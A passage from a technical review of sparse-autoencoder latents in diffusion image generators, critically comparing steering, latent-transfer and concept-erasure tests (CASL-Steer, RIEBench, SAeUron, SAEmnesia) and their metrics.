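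Using more latents therefore improved decoding but made editing worse. These results are compatible because the probe learns a suitable weight for each latent, whereas CASL-Steer multiplies all of them by the same α. Still, they suggest that the best number of latents for decoding a concept may be a poor choice for editing it.

The comparison leaves out the edit that CASL trains, which uses every latent with a multiplier of 1 and includes the constant vector b_Δ. If CASL-Steer had a clearly higher EPR than this full edit, that would be good evidence that selecting a single latent makes the edit more precise.

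### Changing the classifier

EPR depends on the classifier that scores the images. The results above match those for ResNet-18. In the appendix, He and colleagues repeated the measurement with their three other classifiers. The EPRs for smiling show how much the choice matters:

| Classifier | CASL-Steer | SwiftEdit | Asyrp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.465 | 3.359 | 3.199 |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.237 | 4.516 | 3.490 |
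| VGG16 | 3.628 | 4.684 | 3.742 |
| ViT-B/16 | 2.371 | 2.426 | 2.366 |

SwiftEdit leads under three of the four classifiers, though only narrowly under ViT-B/16. Under MobileNetV2 and VGG16, CASL-Steer also scores below Asyrp, which doesn't use an SAE. CASL-Steer's advantage on smiling was the only one in the main comparison that looked too large to be chance, and it disappears when a different classifier scores the images.

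ResNet-18, MobileNetV2 and VGG16 detect smiles about equally well, so poor accuracy on smiles doesn't explain the reversal. But EPR also depends on the scores for the other 39 attributes, and some of these are much less reliable. ResNet-18's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to faces with and without the attribute, is only 63 percent on "big lips" and "oval face", where guessing would give 50 percent. Changes in those two scores may have little to do with lips or the shape of the face.

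CASL-Steer leads the editing methods on all five attributes under ResNet-18. It leads on big noses and blond hair under VGG16, and only on big noses under ViT-B/16. It doesn't lead on smiling, big noses, young or beards under MobileNetV2. Excluding blond hair under MobileNetV2, it leads in 8 of the 19 combinations of attribute and network. Its worst results are for young and beards under ViT-B/16, where it ranks fifth of the six methods.

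On big noses under VGG16, CASL-Steer has the highest EPR of the editing methods, at 0.902, but reconstruction without any edit scores 0.907, so ranking first among editing methods can mean little.

He and colleagues acknowledge that EPR is highly sensitive to the choice of classifier. They recommend using it "primarily as a relative metric within a fixed classifier setting" and supplementing it with CLIP-Score and LPIPS. Fixing the classifier doesn't solve the problem, because a different classifier changes the order of the methods as well as their scores. They don't explain why the ranking should be based on ResNet-18.

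Under all four classifiers, CASL-Steer, SwiftEdit and Asyrp have higher EPRs for smiling than the other three methods. With CASL-Steer, the smile score also changes at least 2.37 times as much as the other scores do on average, well above the ratios of 0.68 to 1.14 for reconstruction. The edit evidently affects smiles more than most other attributes, but the evidence that it does so more precisely than other methods is much weaker.

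### Differences between the methods

The methods in the comparison use different generators. CASL-Steer, Asyrp and BoundaryDiffusion edit the activations of a diffusion model's U-Net. For Asyrp, He and colleagues used a model trained on CelebA-HQ at 256 × 256 pixels. Concept Sliders and MasaCtrl run on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a general text-to-image model, at 512 × 512 pixels. SwiftEdit uses a one-step model at the same resolution.

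A generator trained only on celebrity portraits can turn a face into little except another celebrity portrait, while Stable Diffusion can also change the framing, clothes and background. CASL-Steer's lower LPIPS than MasaCtrl's could therefore come from the generator rather than the latent. Asyrp is the closest comparison because it also shifts the bottleneck, though He and colleagues trained it with different settings.

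CASL learns the column wᵢ from a CLIP loss, and CLIP-Score then uses CLIP to score the edited images. The test portraits are new, so a good score shows that the learned edit works on other faces. But if CLIP doesn't distinguish bared teeth from a smile, training may produce bared teeth and the images may still score well. Asyrp has the same advantage on CLIP-Score, and so does BoundaryDiffusion, which gets its directions from CLIP. The attribute classifiers and ArcFace provide more independent evidence because CASL doesn't use them in training.

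He and colleagues chose α by eye, balancing a visible change against realism. They did not use EPR for this because it requires attribute labels, which many datasets lack. The choice of α may not affect EPR much, but it directly affects the other three measures. A higher α would probably have raised the CLIP-Score for big noses and worsened LPIPS and ArcFace similarity. Plotting each method's side effects over a range of strengths would be more informative than comparing the methods at one setting each.

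They also suggest that common attributes, such as smiling, usually need a smaller α than rare ones. Their own settings don't fit this well, since smiling has an α of 96, which is higher than that of eyeglasses and twice that of big noses.

Human ratings of the edits could help decide between the classifiers. He and colleagues asked ten people to rate edited images from several methods without knowing which method had produced each one. The raters scored how well each image matched the target description, from 1 to 10, and how much the person's identity had changed, from 1 for perfect preservation to 10 for a completely different person. The second scale could have confused some raters because it was titled "Identity Preservation" but a high number meant poor preservation.

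The ratings are in a separate file. The paper says only that their trends largely match EPR, without specifying which classifier's EPR. On smiling, EPR ranks CASL-Steer and SwiftEdit in opposite orders depending on whether it is computed with ResNet-18 or VGG16, so the ratings can't match both. Publishing the average ratings for each method and attribute would show which classifier is closer to human judgment. It would also show whether people notice the side effects that the classifiers detect, and whether they notice changes that none of the 40 labels cover.

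### Controls for the edit

Comparing CASL-Steer with the other five editing methods helps show whether it is a good way to edit faces. The comparison is less useful for the test's purpose, which was to check whether the top-ranked latent represents smiling. The most informative comparisons for that purpose keep the generator and portraits the same and change only the latent or its column, but the EPR results include none.

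For instance, researchers could train a column for a random latent that is active about as often as the top-ranked one and on a similar part of the face. They would adjust α until the smile score changed by the same amount as before. If the random latent also had an EPR of about 4.5 under ResNet-18, the ranking would be no better by this measure than picking a similar latent at random. Repeating the test with 50 or 100 random latents would show how unusual the top-ranked one is.

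They could also steer along the top latent's own decoder direction, as Surkov and colleagues do in SDXL Turbo, and compare its EPR with that of wᵢ.

Two further controls would separate the roles of sᵢ and wᵢ in the shift. Researchers could combine the activation of the smile latent with a column trained for blond hair. If the hair turned blond, that would mean the column determines what the edit adds. They could also ignore sᵢ and apply wᵢ with the same strength at every position. If this had more side effects than the original edit, that would mean the latent reduces side effects by confining the shift to the relevant part of the face.

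## Tests that move latents from one image to another

In CASL-Steer, He and colleagues change a latent that they chose in advance, so a poor edit could mean that they chose badly or that the SAE has no suitable latent. Surkov and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in RIEBench (representation-based image editing benchmark) by moving whole groups of latents. They generate two images that differ in one respect, find the latents that differ between them, and transfer these from one generation to the other. If a bunny then starts to look like a pig, the latents carry enough information about pigs to change the picture, regardless of how anyone would label them.

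### Turning a bunny into a pig

In one example, SDXL Turbo generates two images from the same starting noise, using the prompts "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and "a cute little pig with big eyes". The test edits the bunny image (the target) using latents from the pig image (the source). A segmentation model, Grounded SAM2, outlines the animal in each image.

Surkov and colleagues rank the latents with almost the same score as Cywiński and Deja, but compute it from the two outlined regions instead of large sets of images. The score is a latent's share of the activation in the pig minus its share in the bunny. For example, a latent for snouts with 3 percent of the activation in the pig and none in the bunny would score 0.03. A latent for long ears with none in the pig and 4 percent in the bunny would score −0.04, and a latent for big eyes with 5 percent in both would score 0. The researchers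 would then add the snout latent, subtract the ear latent and leave the eye latent unchanged while the generator draws the bunny again.

To add or subtract a latent, they change the block's update u (its output minus its input) at each position p:

u′(p) = u(p) + A(p) · d

Here d is the latent's decoder direction and A(p) is the strength, which is positive to add the latent, negative to subtract it, and zero outside the chosen region. The snout latent can be added to the bunny even though it is inactive there, because d is a fixed vector and A(p) doesn't depend on the latent's activation. The edit also preserves the part of u that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

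CASL-Steer, by contrast, can't add anything where its latent is inactive. Baker seems to have had this problem when he tried to insert 20 kinds of object into SDXL Turbo's pictures of other objects. With CASL's top latent in down.2.1, the EPR was 0.000 for 13 of the 20. But he couldn't get CASL to work well on this generator with any settings, so his results are weak evidence about how CASL performs on portraits.

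When the edit replaces one object with another, Surkov and colleagues keep the positions from the source, so the snout latent goes where the pig's snout was. The transfer therefore copies some of the pig's layout as well as its latents. In other cases, such as turning a black raven white, the two outlines don't match, and they apply an average value throughout the target's outline instead. (The paper gives conflicting accounts of which edits keep the positions.)

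### The nine kinds of edit

The prompts come from PIE-Bench, an image-editing benchmark with 700 samples in ten categories, as *PreciseEdit* (2026) describes it. Surkov and colleagues left out the "random" category and looked at up to 50 prompt pairs in each of the others. They kept a pair only if both pictures contained everything relevant and the outlines selected the right parts, which left 296 pairs:

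| Edit | Pairs | Example | Block that supplied the most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change object | 36 | bunny to pig | up.0.0 |
| Add object | 27 | flowers in a woman's hair | up.0.0 |
| Delete object | 43 | a lion's laptop | up.0.0 |
| Change content | 21 | calm woman to laughing woman | up.0.0 |
| Change pose | 20 | dog lying down to dog jumping | up.0.0 |
| Change colour | 30 | black raven to white raven | up.0.1 |
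| Change material | 26 | young man to young robot | up.0.1 |
| Change background | 46 | woods to city | up.0.1 |
| Change style | 47 | photograph to pixel art | up.0.1 |

Checking the pairs by hand prevents errors in image generation or segmentation from being counted as failures of the latents. But it also restricts the results to differences that SDXL Turbo draws correctly and Grounded SAM2 can outline. Transfer might work less well on an unfiltered set.

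Deletion works differently from the other edits because the source picture has no laptop latents to transfer. The researchers compare the area inside the laptop's outline with the rest of the same picture. Within the outline, they subtract the latents typical of the laptop and add those typical of its surroundings.

### Comparison with neurons and plain steering

RIEBench measures the LPIPS distance between the edited picture and the original, and the CLIP similarity between the edited picture and the edit prompt (here, the one about the pig). Moving more latents, or moving them at a higher strength, usually increases both. A method is better if it has a higher CLIP similarity at the same LPIPS distance.

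Surkov and colleagues compared three methods. The first transfers latents from SAEs that allow 160 active latents at each position. The second transfers neurons from the ten small feed-forward networks inside each block, which have 51,200 neurons in total. The third, plain activation steering, adds the block's entire update from the pig's outline and subtracts the one from the bunny's.

SAE latents did better than both alternatives in every category except deletion. The paper shows this in a plot but doesn't quantify the lead. Plain steering was also highly effective, and the SAE edits came closer to it as more latents were transferred at strength 1. This is expected, because adding all of the pig's latents and subtracting all of the bunny's gives the difference between two reconstructions, which equals the steering vector apart from reconstruction error.

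The SAE's advantage over steering must therefore come mostly from leaving some latents out. Steering can only scale the whole difference, including any part unrelated to pigs. Neurons can also be selected, but they did worse, which suggests that the SAE separates the useful part of the difference from the rest more cleanly. However, the comparison with neurons isn't quite equal, because the neurons sit inside the block, where its later layers can still alter their effect, while the SAE edits change the block's final update.

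The deletion edits often failed because the object reappeared somewhere else in the picture. This is probably because the prompt still includes a laptop, and subtracting latents on the table doesn't stop the cross-attention layers from putting one somewhere else.

Both measures have limitations. CLIP similarity rewards any resemblance to the edit prompt, and the prompts for the pig and the bunny differ by only one word, so an unedited bunny already matches much of the text. A blend of the two animals, which Surkov and colleagues describe in this example, can score higher still without being a convincing pig. LPIPS penalizes even the intended change, because a perfect pig still differs from a bunny. It also covers the whole picture, so it can't distinguish a new snout from a new background. *PreciseEdit* measures the background and the edited region separately, and RIEBench's outlines could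 allow the same.

### Which block matters for which edit

The last column of the table above is based on how many of the selected latents came from each block. The block up.0.0 contributed the most latents for objects, content and pose, and up.0.1 contributed the most for colour, material, background and style. This broadly agrees with the "detail" and "style" roles inferred from the top images. Few of the selected latents came from mid.0 or down.2.1. Surkov and colleagues found the low count for down.2.1 surprising because its latents had strong effects in their interactive edits.

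Latents are ranked only by how much their share of the activation differs between the two pictures, so the number selected doesn't measure their effect. Both pictures start from the same noise and have nearly the same prompt, so their composition is probably similar. Latents for composition would then rank low, even if changing them would transform the picture.

Two other measurements test the effect more directly. Surkov and colleagues changed each latent in proportion to its activation and measured how much the pixels changed inside and outside the area where it was active. Baker used SAEs from the same project to insert objects. He selected a few latents for each object, added their decoder directions inside the outline of whatever the picture already showed, and then calculated the EPR from an object classifier's scores.

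| Block | Pixel change inside active area | Pixel change outside it | EPR for inserted objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 148 | 116 | 2.64 |
| mid.0 | 69 | 32 | 0.78 |
| up.0.0 | 105 | 38 | 1.26 |
| up.0.1 | 125 | 27 | 1.40 |

The pixel changes are for the strongest reduction tested, on a scale that runs to 765. (The paper's caption reverses "inside" and "outside", but the order used here fits the paper's text.) The weak result for mid.0 agrees with its low count in RIEBench. The block down.2.1 has the largest effect on the pixels and is the best place to insert an object. In Baker's tests, it had the highest EPR at all three strength settings with all four methods of choosing latents that steer along decoder directions. Surkov and colleagues' conference slides also list "add object" as a role of down.2.1, although the RIEBench count for adding objects favours up.0.0.

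The two findings are compatible if the edits require different kinds of change. Generating a sandwich in place of a bear requires a new composition, for which down.2.1 seems best. Adding flowers to hair, in a picture that already has the right layout, may only require local detail. The pixel measurements also show that an edit can spread well beyond the mask, which only controls where researchers add a vector. In down.2.1, the area outside the mask changed almost as much as the area inside.

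### From one denoising step to many

Surkov and colleagues trained these SAEs only on pictures that SDXL Turbo made in a single step, but ran RIEBench with the model in four-step mode. The results above are therefore evidence that the latents remain useful in a setting the SAEs were not trained on.

They also tried the SAEs on SDXL base, the slower model from which SDXL Turbo was distilled (trained to produce similar pictures in fewer steps). They generated 100 pictures with each model, using 4 steps for Turbo and 20 for the base model, and measured how much of the variance in activations the SAEs with 160 active latents explained at each step. The SAEs reconstructed 25,600 activations per step for Turbo and 102,400 for the base model, whose feature maps have four times as many positions. They report that explained variance stayed high throughout, but give the values only in a plot. The same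 directions may fit both models because Turbo was distilled from the base model.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a latent has the same effect in both models. For SDXL base, the evidence of an effect is example pictures, such as a cat and a pirate whose faces take on a tiger's stripes, rather than RIEBench scores. Xu and colleagues offer some independent support for transfer between models. They trained SAEs on SANA-Sprint, a one-step diffusion transformer, and reused them to steer its multi-step teacher.

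SDXL base also needs a different way of adding latents, because it uses classifier-free guidance. At each step, the generator predicts the noise once with the prompt (ε₁) and once without it (ε₀), then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε₀ + w · (ε₁ − ε₀)

The guidance weight w is usually well above 1. Suppose that adding a latent changes the noise prediction by the same amount, δ, in the runs with and without the prompt. If researchers add the latent to both runs, δ cancels in the difference that w multiplies, so the total change is only δ. Adding it only to the run with the prompt gives wδ, and also subtracting it from the run without the prompt gives (2w − 1)δ. With w = 5, these changes are δ, 5δ and 9δ.

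Surkov and colleagues saw the same pattern with a latent for tiger texture. Adding it to both runs had no visible effect, even at twice the strength. Adding it only to the run with the prompt worked, and also subtracting it from the other run worked best. Subtraction therefore isn't necessary, and it may help partly by making the edit stronger. SDXL Turbo doesn't use guidance by default, so the problem doesn't arise there.

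Surkov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for FLUX Schnell on one-step activations from layer 18, which had larger activations than other layers and strongly influenced the picture in several exploratory tests. They used a million prompts and a random tenth of the positions in each picture. The SAE has 12,288 latents, of which 20 are active at a time. Its latents could also steer four-step generation in FLUX Schnell and 25-step generation in a related model, FLUX dev, though again the evidence is a set of examples. To get good results, they added each decoder direction to the output of layer 18 and of every later layer, so the examples can't show how much a change at layer 18 alone would achieve.

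### A group of latents or a single one

A successful transfer supports the claim that a group of latents writes a concept into the image, but it doesn't support that claim for any single latent in the group. Some RIEBench edits move 160 latents at once. If each contributes a small part of what makes a pig look like a pig, moving them all will change the animal, although nobody would label any one of them "pig". Transfer is therefore a good test when a concept is split across many latents, because it can detect the concept in the SAE even when every test of a single latent fails.

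The test also selects new latents for every pair of pictures. The latents that turn one bunny into a pig may be mostly different from those that work for the next bunny, so a high average score doesn't show that any latent has a stable meaning. Steering with one named latent tests this, because the same direction has to work in every picture. If steering fails, the SAE may still represent the concept with several latents.

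Xu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 1,000 edits, such as making a dress red. For each edit, they used a text search to find one latent and added its decoder direction inside the object's outline. For comparison, they built a dense direction from the full activations of paired source and target pictures. The single latent achieved up to 86 percent of the dense direction's gain in similarity to the requested text. That figure is the best result among several configurations, and the researchers chose the most favourable strength separately for each edit. In one example, doubling the strength brought no further gain in the target region and nearly doubled the LPIPS distance outside it.

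Results with small groups vary greatly between concepts. When Baker inserted objects through down.2.1, the EPR was 5.35 for dogs but 0.91 for rabbits. Each value comes from only 19 pictures, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

RIEBench could help researchers find out how many latents a concept needs. They could select latents using one pair of bunny and pig images, apply the same latents to other bunny images, and then remove latents one at a time until the pig disappears. If a single latent still worked on most of the images, it would be a much better candidate for the label "pig" than one that works only as part of a group chosen for each image.

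## Tests that remove a concept from generated images

If a latent carries the concept of a dog, suppressing it while the generator draws a dog in a garden should remove the dog and leave the garden. The missing dog would support the claim that the latent helps put dogs in images, and the intact garden would support the claim that it affects only dogs. Removal can also show that the generator needs the latent to draw dogs, which adding a concept can't. A latent that adds a dog to a picture may be only one of several ways the generator draws dogs, but if suppressing the latent makes dogs disappear, the other ways weren't enough.

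Researchers call removing a concept from a model's output concept erasure or unlearning, and they want it mainly to block nudity and copyrighted styles. Erasing a concept with an SAE leaves the generator's weights unchanged, so detaching the SAE brings the concept back.

### How SAeUron and SAEmnesia suppress a latent

In SAeUron, Cywiński and Deja insert an SAE after one cross-attention block of Stable Diffusion 1.5. At each denoising step, they change the latents that scored highest for the concept and pass the decoded result to the next block. A selected latent i with value sᵢ changes as follows:

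s′ᵢ = γ · mᵢ(c) · sᵢ if sᵢ > mᵢ, and s′ᵢ = sᵢ otherwise

Here mᵢ is the latent's average activation on all the validation images, mᵢ(c) is its average on images with the concept, and γ is a negative number. Suppose a dog latent averages 0.1 overall and 0.5 on dogs, and γ is −15. A value of 2 at some position becomes −15 × 0.5 × 2 = −15, but a value of 0.05 stays the same because it is below the overall average. This threshold keeps the method from changing pictures in which the latent is only weakly active.

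In the example, the method subtracts 7.5 times as much of the decoder direction as the latent had added, whereas setting the latent to zero would remove only what it had added. Subtracting that much might erase a dog even if other latents or blocks also represent it, so success doesn't show that the concept was in this latent alone.

SAEmnesia applies the same rule to the concept's assigned latent only. Cassano and colleagues found that it needs smaller multipliers, with an average γ of −6.6 across the 20 objects, compared with about −21 when they ran SAeUron. They link this to the higher scores of the supervised latents. A smaller multiplier doesn't mean that the intervention is gentler, because if training doubles a latent's activation, both sᵢ and mᵢ(c) double, and a quarter of the old γ gives the same s′ᵢ.

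### Measuring removal with UnlearnCanvas

The benchmark of 20 objects and 50 styles that both methods use is *UnlearnCanvas* (2024). The test prompts all have the form "An image of dogs in Cubism style". Image classifiers then name the object and the style in each generated picture, which gives three measures when the target is an object:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of pictures from prompts with the removed object in which the classifier does not recognise that object.
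- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures of the other 19 objects that the classifier still names correctly.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of pictures in which it still names the style correctly.

Researchers usually average the three scores. If the classifiers made no mistakes, an unchanged generator would score 0, 100 and 100, for an average of 66.7, so an average in the sixties is little or no better than making no change.

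| Method | Unlearning accuracy (%) | Other objects retained (%) | Styles retained (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEmnesia | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 91.51 |
| SAeUron, run by Cassano and colleagues | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 82.29 |
| SAeUron, reported by Cywiński and Deja | 78.82 | 95.47 | 95.58 | 89.96 |
| SalUn | 86.91 | 96.35 | 99.59 | 94.28 |
| ESD | 92.15 | 55.78 | 44.23 | 64.05 |

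SAEmnesia leads SAeUron by 9.2 points in the comparison by Cassano and colleagues, but by only about 1.6 points against the scores in SAeUron's own paper. The two sets of SAeUron scores probably differ because of tuning. The multipliers in the original paper average about −12, and the stronger ones in the rerun removed more objects but did more damage to everything else. SAEmnesia removes far more than SAeUron did in its original paper, but preserves the rest somewhat less well.

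SalUn, which doesn't use latents, has the highest average in the table. It uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for the concept, then fine-tunes them. A good benchmark score therefore shows that a method removes objects well, but doesn't show that any latent matches an object. ESD, which also fine-tunes the generator, scores slightly below the 66.7 obtained by leaving the generator unchanged.

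Styles are much easier to remove. Cywiński and Deja suppressed a single latent at each step, with γ = −1 for every style, and reached 95.8 percent unlearning accuracy while retaining 99.1 percent of other styles and 99.4 percent of objects. When they removed 49 of the 50 styles at once, they retained 96.7 percent accuracy on the remaining style and 95.0 percent on objects. This is the best evidence for exclusivity from the removal tests, and it comes from an SAE trained without labels. The result may be partly due to the fine-tuned generator, which had learned 50 clearly distinct styles from the benchmark's pictures.

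### From 210 settings to 7

For each object, SAeUron's user has to choose a multiplier and the number of latents to suppress. Cassano and colleagues tried 7 multipliers and 30 latent counts, for a total of 210 combinations. SAEmnesia always suppresses one latent, which leaves only the 7 multipliers to try, a reduction of 96.67 percent.

The search is smaller because the user decides in advance to suppress one latent. The same choice is possible with SAeUron, which was tested that way on styles. Supervision makes one latent enough to remove most objects well, but it wasn't enough for nudity. On 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, a detector found 743 exposed body parts in the output of the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. Suppressing SAEmnesia's top latent left 47, and suppressing the top two left 9. SAeUron left 18, but according to Cassano and colleagues it had to suppress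 205 latents. If the user has to check whether one latent or two work better, the search grows, though it remains far smaller than 210.

### Removing nine objects in sequence

If each latent represents one object and nothing else, removing several objects should affect the remaining ones very little. Cassano and colleagues removed nine objects cumulatively, starting with bears, then cats, and ending with waterfalls. With all nine suppressed, unlearning accuracy was 92.4 percent for SAEmnesia and 64 percent for SAeUron. Retention, the average of the two retain accuracies, was only 60.9 percent for SAEmnesia and 48.4 percent for SAeUron.

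Cassano and colleagues present this as evidence that SAEmnesia scales better, and it does scale better than SAeUron. But the result is still poor for exclusivity. SAEmnesia's retention averages about 90 percent when it removes one object and drops by roughly 29 points when it removes nine, so nearly four in ten classifications of things that should have stayed are wrong.

The likely explanations are that the suppressed latents may also represent parts of other objects, or that the nine combined pushes may damage the picture so badly that the classifiers fail on everything. Shared latents would mostly harm similar objects, such as dogs after the removal of cats, while general damage would also harm unrelated objects and styles. The two averages don't help distinguish between these explanations, but the errors for each remaining object would.

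### Cats, dogs and cartoon dogs

In SAEmnesia, cats and dogs still share their most active latent at 10 of the 50 denoising steps. Suppressing it to remove cats will also affect dogs, and the threshold does not prevent this because the latent is strongly active on both animals. Cassano and colleagues acknowledge that similar objects still interfere with each other, and suggest penalising correlations between them during training, with a larger penalty for more similar pairs. Cywiński and Deja report the same difficulty for SAeUron.

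The benchmark average can hide this kind of failure. Suppose removing cats also ruins every image of a dog but leaves images of the other 18 objects perfect. In-domain retention would then be 18/19, or 94.7 percent, higher than SAEmnesia's actual average. A fairer test of exclusivity would report the worst-affected object alongside the average.

A stricter test removes a combination, such as dogs in cartoon style, while keeping dogs in other styles and other objects in cartoon style. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning*, ran it on SAeUron, on SAEmnesia and on their own method, SAEParate. They measured retention separately for style, for object and for unrelated prompts:

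| Method | Combination removed (%) | Style consistency (%) | Object consistency (%) | Unrelated prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 63.00 | 16.98 | 75.84 | 71.90 |
| SAEmnesia, adapted | 81.00 | 59.58 | 11.18 | 54.60 |
| SAEParate | 94.11 | 93.49 | 91.66 | 98.82 |

The two older methods removed much that they should have kept. But SAEmnesia has separate latents for dogs and cartoon style and none for the combination, so suppressing either one will also change other pictures of dogs or other cartoons. Its low scores are therefore only weak evidence that its dog latent represents more than dogs. The scores for unrelated prompts are more worrying, because pictures with neither dogs nor cartoon style should have stayed the same.

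SAEParate trains the SAE to reduce this sharing. It adds a layer to the encoder and uses a contrastive loss that makes codes for the same concept more alike and codes for different concepts less alike. The loss gives more weight to positions that attend to the concept's words in the prompt. In single-object removal, the latents selected for different objects no longer overlapped, and the three benchmark measures averaged 95.1 percent, slightly above SalUn's average. Kim and colleagues also removed five objects in sequence and report that SAeUron's retention collapsed while SAEParate's did not. They had an interest in showing the older methods' weaknesses, so an outside group should repeat the comparison. Still, the results suggest that much of the interference comes from how the SAE was trained rather than from the generator.

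### Missing objects and damaged pictures

Unlearning accuracy rises whenever the classifier does not detect the removed concept. If that concept is a cat, an image of the intended empty sofa and a grey smear both count as successes. *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) points out that these accuracies mainly indicate whether a concept is present, so judging image quality requires looking at the images.

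*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed check of the pictures. Three of its five authors also worked on SAEmnesia, so the evaluation isn't independent, though it is unusually critical of their earlier method. They used Qwen2-VL, a model that accepts images and text, to check each picture for artifacts, such as large blank patches that broke with the style around them. It found artifacts in 2 percent of pictures from the unmodified generator, 57 percent after removal with SAeUron and 49.8 percent after removal with SAEmnesia. For SAeUron, the rate was 88.2 percent when removing cats and 98 percent when removing birds.

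The true artifact rate may be even higher. On a subset of 150 images, a majority of the 18 human raters saw artifacts in 90.7 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures and in none of the unmodified ones. Qwen2-VL had found artifacts in 39.5 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures. The example pictures in the SAEmnesia paper look clean partly because they were made with γ = −1 and with the latent suppressed only in the last 25 steps, whereas the benchmark scores come from stronger multipliers applied at every step.

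The artifacts probably occur because suppression changes the activations so much. Normal activations in this block have a length of about 100, but some reach 1,000 after suppression. With the median multiplier, 51.3 percent of SAeUron's activations and 44.7 percent of SAEmnesia's had lengths outside the normal range. The later layers were never trained on such inputs, so they may produce a grey patch even if the latent has little to do with cats.

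Using a weaker negative multiplier doesn't fully solve the problem. In an example with horses, strong multipliers damaged the picture and weaker ones left part of the horse. Even a weak negative multiplier removes the latent's whole contribution wherever the latent exceeds the threshold, so what remained of the horse must have come from somewhere else, such as other latents, positions below the threshold or other blocks.

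### Using the latent only to find the object

*Look But Don't Touch* also tests patch embedding replacement, a way to remove objects without pushing along a latent's direction. The method uses the selected latents only to find the positions that contain the object, then overwrites the activations there with activations from randomly chosen positions elsewhere in the same picture. Artifacts fell to 16.3 percent with SAeUron's latents and 15.5 percent with SAEmnesia's.

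| Latents and method | Unlearning accuracy (%) | Other objects retained (%) | Styles retained (%) | Pictures with artifacts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron, suppression | 87.16 | 85.57 | 74.14 | 57.0 |
| SAeUron, replacement | 85.37 | 81.14 | 86.55 | 16.3 |
| SAEmnesia, suppression | 94.65 | 91.39 | 88.48 | 49.8 |
| SAEmnesia, replacement | 91.37 | 91.92 | 97.97 | 15.5 |

Both methods use the same latents, so comparing them helps separate the effects of the latents from those of the push. Style retention rose by more than 9 points in both cases, so much of the earlier loss of style came from the push. Retention of other objects hardly changed for SAEmnesia and fell for SAeUron. This could be because the latents also respond to similar objects, which replacement would then overwrite too.

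Cassano and colleagues conclude that the latents are better at detecting concepts than at controlling them. The replacement results support the claim about detection, since the latents mark the right part of the picture well enough to remove the object. They don't show that the latents can control concepts, because the method never uses the latents' decoder directions. The detection is also incomplete. With SAeUron's latents, overwriting only the marked positions gave an unlearning accuracy of 49 percent, compared with 85 percent when the method also overwrote the positions next to them. The neighbouring activations evidently contain enough of the object for the generator to redraw it.

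Two simple controls would make suppression itself a better test. The first is to set the latent to zero, which removes its contribution without adding an unnatural one. The second is to compare the result with a push of the same length on a similar random latent. The CASL-Steer tests also lack this comparison.

### Other routes to the concept

Removal tests are limited even when they leave no artifacts, because the SAE covers only one block. Other cross-attention layers can still draw the dog from the prompt, which is probably how deleted laptops reappeared in RIEBench. If a dog remains after its latent is suppressed, another block may be producing it, even if the latent represents dogs well in its own block.

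Cassano and colleagues suppressed latents in the up.0.1 block of SDXL Turbo and removed objects in only 13.9 percent of pictures. The choice of block may explain this weak result, since Surkov and colleagues associated up.0.1 with colour and style. SAEmnesia raised the removal rate to 63.6 percent on the same generator, but retained only 45.2 percent of the other objects. The average of these two figures is 54.4 percent, barely above the 50 percent that the unmodified generator would score. Cassano and colleagues call these results preliminary because the benchmark's classifiers were trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures and may misjudge pictures from another model.

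Successful removal in a test doesn't show that the generator has lost the concept. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) compares generators that were made to unlearn a style with generators trained without it. When prompted for Van Gogh, the generators trained without his paintings produced images in a consistent but wrong style, while the unlearned ones produced inconsistent or neutral images. A classifier counts both as successful removal. Removal is also less reliable against prompts written to bring the concept back.

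### Removing the concept from the text

Changing the text before it reaches the image network affects all the cross-attention layers at once. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained an SAE on activations from the text encoder, the separate network that turns a prompt into vectors. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they used the tenth of its 12 layers. To remove a concept, they write a phrase for it, encode the phrase, and add a multiple of the decoded result to the prompt's activation x:

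x′ = x + λ · D · s(phrase)

D contains the SAE's decoder directions, s(phrase) is the sparse code for the phrase, and a negative λ removes the concept. The nudity test used a list of words such as "naked" and "exposed". The rate of unsafe images fell from 17.8 to 0.36 percent on the inappropriate prompts that Cywiński and Deja also used. Ordinary pictures matched their captions almost as well as before, with a CLIP score of 30.8, down from 31.3.

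Kim and Ghadiyaram chose the text encoder partly for convenience, since users can specify a concept in words and many generators share the same text encoder. But successfully removing a concept this way, as with the prompt edits of El Harzli and colleagues, provides little evidence about latents in the image network, because that network doesn't draw a dog when its input doesn't mention one.

The formula subtracts every latent that is active for the phrase, up to 32 for each token (a word or part of a word), so this isn't a test of a single latent in the text encoder either. Apart from a constant and the reconstruction error, the formula subtracts the phrase's own activation. Comparing the results with those from subtracting that activation directly, without an SAE, would show how much the sparse code adds. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026)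 edits only the latents in the text encoder that match a particular person, using one SAE for all eight people in the study. Its results could show whether latents in the text encoder represent similar people separately.

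## Tests of when a latent acts during denoising

A generator that takes 50 denoising steps runs the same layer 50 times, on inputs that range from pure noise to an almost finished picture. A latent may match a concept at only some of these steps, so a claim that it represents dogs is incomplete without the steps at which the claim holds. In SAEmnesia, for example, cats and dogs shared their most active latent at some steps but not others.

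"When a latent acts" can mean when someone can read the concept from the latent, when changing the latent still changes the picture, or when the concept first enters the activations. These times can differ. Near the end of generation, a latent may show exactly where the dog is, although it is far too late to move the dog.

### Layout before detail

Generators form the layout of a picture early in denoising. *CAST* (2026) examined this in three recent models by computing the clean image implied by each step's prediction and measuring its CLIP similarity to the prompt. The similarity rose steeply and then levelled off. The sharpest bend came after 11 percent of the denoising process in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14 percent in Qwen-Image-2512 and 21 percent in FLUX.2-dev, when the main layout was already visible.

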